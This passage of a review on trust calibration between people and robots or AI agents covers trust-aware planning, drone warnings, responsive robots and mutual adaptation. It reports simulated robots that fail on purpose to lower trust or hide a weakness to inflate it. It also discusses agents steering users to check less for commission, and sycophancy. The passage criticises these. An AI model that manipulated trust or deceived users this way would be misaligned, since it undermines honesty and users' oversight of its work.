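The second model predicts whether the person will step in. Trust determines *b*, the person's belief that the robot will succeed with this object. The expected score from holding back, *x*, is *b* × (score for success) + (1 − *b*) × (score for failure). The model calculates the probability of holding back as 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), which is 50% when *x* is zero. The table shows this probability for three levels of belief.

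| Belief that the robot will succeed | Lets it take a bottle | Lets it take the can | Lets it take the glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62% | 27% | 5% |
| 75% | 68% | 62% | 50% |
| 90% | 71% | 80% | 86% |

A person who doubts the robot will usually let it take a bottle but hardly ever the glass. If the person lets it take the can, they probably trust it, so the robot raises its estimate of their trust. It then chooses the sequence of actions with the highest expected score, taking into account how each action will change the person's trust and therefore their later choices.

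When the trust-aware robot never failed, it moved the bottles first, then the can and finally the glass. Chen and colleagues compared it with a robot that ignored trust and moved the most valuable object first. Among 201 people online, participants stepped in 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass with the trust-aware robot. Among 20 people who worked with a real arm, the reductions were 100% and 71%. The trust-aware robot also led to significantly higher scores in both experiments. Average trust over the task was about the same for the two robots, so the trust-aware one did better by waiting until trust was high enough rather than by building more of it.

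This is a good result for calibration, because the robot could move the glass and the people who stopped it trusted it too little. But it doesn't show that the robot needed to track trust, because neither experiment included a robot that always started with the easy objects, which might have done as well. The evidence that trust improves predictions of when people step in is also weak. Adding trust to the model improved its fit by about three units of log-likelihood but required at least three more parameters, and by a common rule of thumb each added parameter should improve the fit by about one unit.

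The robot behaved more unusually in simulations where it dropped the glass 90% of the time. The best outcome was now for the person to step in, so too much trust was the problem. Chen and colleagues let the robot fail on purpose. It reached for the can first to see what the person would do. If they stepped in, their trust was already low, so it went on to the glass. If they held back, it deliberately failed with the bottles to lower their trust before it tried the glass. Chen and colleagues didn't test this robot with participants, so the simulations show what the planner would choose if the models are right, not how people would respond.

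### Warning users who rely too much

The arm had no voice, but an agent that can communicate could warn people not to rely on it, which is more direct than failing on purpose. Okamura and Yamada tested such warnings in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, where people flew a simulated drone along a road and looked for potholes. At each checkpoint, they could use the drone's automatic inspection or examine a photograph themselves.

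The system infers trust from the user's choices rather than asking about it. It compares the probability that the drone will inspect correctly with the probability that the user will. Choosing automatic inspection when the user would do better counts as overtrust, and choosing to inspect by hand when the drone would do better counts as undertrust. To avoid reacting to a single choice, the system gives a warning only if the user overtrusts the drone now and did so at one or both of the previous two checkpoints.

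The automatic inspection was right 90% of the time in good weather. A storm began after six checkpoints, and the automatic inspection's accuracy fell to 50%, while people who inspected by hand stayed above 80%. An on-screen gauge showed everyone this drop in reliability. One group received no warnings, and each of the other groups received one type of warning: a red sign, a falling tone, a cartoon drone with expressive eyes, or the sentence "This choice might not be a good idea." The results come from the 116 people who reached at least 15 checkpoints.

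| Warning | Inspected by hand in good weather | Inspected by hand in the storm | Correct in the storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Red sign | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Cartoon drone | 20% | 37% | 62% |
| Sentence | 17% | 63% | 72% |

Without a warning, people hardly changed their behaviour, although they could see both the storm and the gauge. All four warnings led people to inspect more by hand, and the sentence had the largest effect. People who saw the sentence were also significantly better at telling potholes from clear road than people who saw no warning. The differences in overall accuracy were not significant, but they were about as large as the differences in manual inspection would produce. If people are right 87% of the time by hand and the drone is right 50% of the time, inspecting 63% of checkpoints by hand should give 73% accuracy, and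 inspecting 22% should give 58%.

This result adds to the findings on transparency, because the gauge disclosed the right information and people still didn't use it. The sentence linked that information to the choice they had just made. It also came close to telling them what to do, so they may have obeyed it without revising their trust. Only 7% of the sentence group triggered a warning at the last checkpoint, compared with 45% at the first one in the storm period analysed, which is one sign of a more lasting change. But the storm never ended, so the experiment didn't test whether these people would have gone back to the drone once it was reliable again, or stayed wary and moved from overtrust to undertrust.

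The method also depends on knowing how well the user and the agent each do the task. Okamura and Yamada controlled the drone's accuracy and chose images that people could judge well. An email agent would have to determine whether the user writes better replies to suppliers than it does. The user may also rely on the agent for reasons other than the quality of its work. In the drone study, an automatic inspection took about 10 seconds and a manual one about 15, so a person in a hurry might have accepted more errors to save time. Okamura and Yamada suggest adjusting the comparison for such preferences, but the system would then have to estimate them too.

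Warnings also take up attention, and *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* notes that constantly monitoring reliability information can increase people's workload, which is one reason researchers have turned to adaptive methods. One later method, the Predictive Reliance Calibrator, estimates how likely the user is to rely on the machine with and without a cue before deciding whether to show it.

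### Robots that respond to the person

Adapting an agent's manner seems less risky than adapting its initiative, and it may matter most when people did not choose to deal with a machine, as when a robot examines a patient. A 2018 paper by Fischer, Weigelin and Bodenhagen, cited in *A transparency-based action model implemented in a robotic physical trainer* (2024), studied transparency and adaptability as ways to increase trust in medical robots. Work by the same researchers and their colleagues in clinical settings found that transparency can raise trust, that communication can make a robot more transparent, and that people trust a robot more if it speaks than if it only guides them by touch. But a robot that says "I'll slow down, since you seem tense" has both adapted to the patient and explained what it is doing, so an experiment has to vary adaptation and explanation separately to find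 out which one patients respond to.

People's sense that a robot adapts to them may also reflect how well things are going. In *The role of successful human-robot interaction on trust*, Bender, El Faramawy and colleagues (2021) had 15 people carry a table with a robot designed to help older people lift heavy things. The more adaptive people thought the robot was, the more they trusted it, and both ratings were lower after a failure. People may think worse of a robot in every way after it drops its end of the table.

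Heron and Lau (2026), in *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, compared two versions of Misty, a small robot that held spoken conversations on its own. People worked with Misty to find out who had taken a missing robot and where that robot was. The neutral version answered questions and briefly checked in after a silence. The responsive version also looked for signs of hesitation or frustration and offered encouragement, clarification or a way to approach the problem.

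| Average (0 to 100) | Neutral robot (10 people) | Responsive robot (14 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Trust as experienced during the task | 39 | 67 |
| Judgement of the robot's performance | 59 | 77 |
| Task accuracy | 60 | 66 |

Trust was much higher with the responsive robot, but accuracy was not reliably different. This could be overtrust, but the study can't establish that. In the part of the task that needed the robot's help, 9 of 14 people found the culprit with the responsive robot, compared with 3 of 10 with the neutral one. That difference could be due to chance, or it could be a real benefit that the study was too small to confirm. Coders judged that the responsive robot gave helpful guidance in 84% of exchanges, compared with 68% for the neutral one, so some of the extra trust may have been deserved.

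The responsive robot also differed from the neutral one in too many ways to show that adaptation caused the gain in trust. It encouraged people in 36% of exchanges, while the neutral robot never did, and it said "we" and "let's" far more often. A robot that praised everyone on a fixed schedule might have gained just as much trust. Heron and Lau call the study a pilot and acknowledge that they changed many things at once and that assignment to groups was only partly random.

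The trust advantage also depended on whether the robot understood what people were saying. The main results exclude five people whose speech the robot failed to recognise in more than 60% of exchanges. Including them reduced the estimated advantage from around 13–15 points to about 7, which was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. An agent can't adapt to a person it misunderstands, and responding confidently to the wrong mood may be worse than not responding at all.

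### Steering trust upwards

An agent that can correct a user's trust can also inflate it. Chen and colleagues simulated a version of the table-clearing robot designed to maximise trust instead of the team's score. Like the other version, it usually dropped the glass. It reached for the glass first, when people trusted it least and were most likely to step in, because a person who steps in doesn't see it fail. Nobody programmed the robot to hide its weakness; the strategy came from maximising trust. The team's average score was −1.65, compared with −1.36 for the version that maximised the score.

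A company could have reasons to want more trust than its agent deserves. The trip agent that gets a commission on some hotels would earn more if users checked its hotel choices less. If it learned which users relax after a joke and which relax after a detailed explanation, it could use whichever made each user check less. Even without bad intentions, an agent that learns from users' approval may become sycophantic because people approve of being agreed with.

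Defenders of adaptation can reply that the agent should aim for accurate trust rather than high trust. This aim would rule out the trust-maximising robot, but it also differs somewhat from maximising performance. The score-maximising robot lowered trust in the simulation because its reward matched the person's interests. If its reward were the commission, the same planning method would not correct overtrust that increased the commission. When the robot deliberately failed to move the bottles, people's trust became more accurate for the glass but less accurate for the bottles, which it was able to move. The model couldn't capture this loss of accuracy because it represents trust as a single number.

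It also couldn't register the dishonesty. Chen and colleagues assume that people judge the robot mainly by its ability, since it shares their goal and they don't expect it to deceive them. A robot that fails on purpose gives people a reason to expect deception. Someone who found out might reasonably doubt every later failure and success.

For this reason, the agent should also disclose that it is adapting, and how. A useful test of a method is whether it still works after the agent discloses it. "I often drop glasses, so you may want to take this one" works just as well when the user knows why the robot says it, but dropping a bottle on purpose works only if the user doesn't know it was deliberate. The drone's warnings pass the test, while a joke timed to stop someone checking a hotel booking fails it. Warmth is harder to classify, since people can enjoy a friendly manner while knowing that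 it is designed, and still check less carefully because of it.

Disclosure would also let the user actually give the permission that the agent had only inferred. After the user has approved 60 replies, the agent could say that it plans to send similar ones without a preview and ask whether that is all right. If it just stopped asking, it would change an established routine without notice, much like the robot that silently left its usual route in the experiment by Kox and colleagues. The user might not object until a reply went wrong.

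It is unclear how well disclosure protects people. Neither the table-clearing experiments nor the drone study compared people who knew the system was tracking their trust with people who did not. Users may ignore a notice about adaptation as readily as participants ignored the drone's gauge, and a company that wants more trust can write the notice to reassure them. A promise to aim for accuracy is more credible if someone outside the company can measure both the agent's reliability and how much users rely on it.

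### When both sides change

Users also adapt to an agent. They learn which requests it handles well, phrase things in ways it interprets correctly and stop checking what it usually gets right. *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams* (de Visser, Momen and colleagues) defines such calibration as a process in which people and machines continuously adjust their beliefs, attitudes and behaviour to each other to improve both trust and performance. The process is partly passive, as each partner observes the other and decides how far to rely on it. It becomes active when a partner who is aware of the process deliberately tries to influence it, whether to help calibration or to hamper it.

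Some evidence suggests that mutual adjustment can work. *Getting to Know One Another* (2020) tested a planning method for robots that accounts for what the human and the robot each believe about the other's intentions and capabilities. Making these beliefs more accurate over repeated interactions improved the team's performance and raised people's trust. Higher trust is a good sign here because it came with better performance, though both can rise without trust matching performance.

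Mutual adaptation makes calibration harder to measure, partly because the agent's ability changes. If a user repeats the same task with an unchanging system, their trust should settle near its real ability, as *Multi-device trust transfer* describes. But suppose an agent improves by half a percentage point with every task as it learns the user's habits, and the user's trust closes a tenth of the gap between them each time. The gap settles at 0.5/0.1, or 5 points, so the user will undertrust the agent by that much for as long as it keeps improving. They would overtrust it by the same amount if it were getting worse at that rate. A single measurement could make this user look biased even though they are learning sensibly.

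Adaptation also changes which decisions researchers can observe. User B from the earlier example accepted 76 of 80 right answers and 4 of 20 wrong ones. Suppose the agent learns to handle 70 easy cases without asking, 68 of them correctly, and brings B only the other 30, where its answers are right in 12 cases and wrong in 18. B is as careful as before and still accepts 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones.

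| | Agent asks about everything | Agent asks about hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Answers B sees | 100 | 30 |
| Answers B accepts | 80 | 15 |
| B's acceptance rate | 80% | 50% |
| Wrong answers that go through | 4 | 5.6 |

B's acceptance rate has fallen from 80% to 50%, although B's judgement and the agent's accuracy haven't changed. A researcher reading the logs might conclude that B had lost trust. An agent that infers trust from behaviour could make the same mistake and start asking about easy cases again. B's acceptance rate would then rise, and the agent would infer that trust had recovered.

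Asking B directly doesn't solve the problem, because people can misjudge whether their trust matches the system, just as people in Yan's experiment misjudged how much control they had. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* points out that measuring calibration requires independent evidence of how well the system performs. The study had no such evidence, so it relied on people's own judgement.

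Researchers could keep some things fixed while the rest adapts. They could give the agent the same test tasks every month and record its version each time. They could also have it ask B about a small random sample of the cases it would normally handle alone, so that B's decisions on those cases remained comparable over time. If B went from accepting 20% of the wrong answers in that sample to accepting 40%, B would really be checking less carefully. B would have to answer a few unnecessary questions, and the sample would need to include some of the agent's mistakes, which become rarer as the agent improves.
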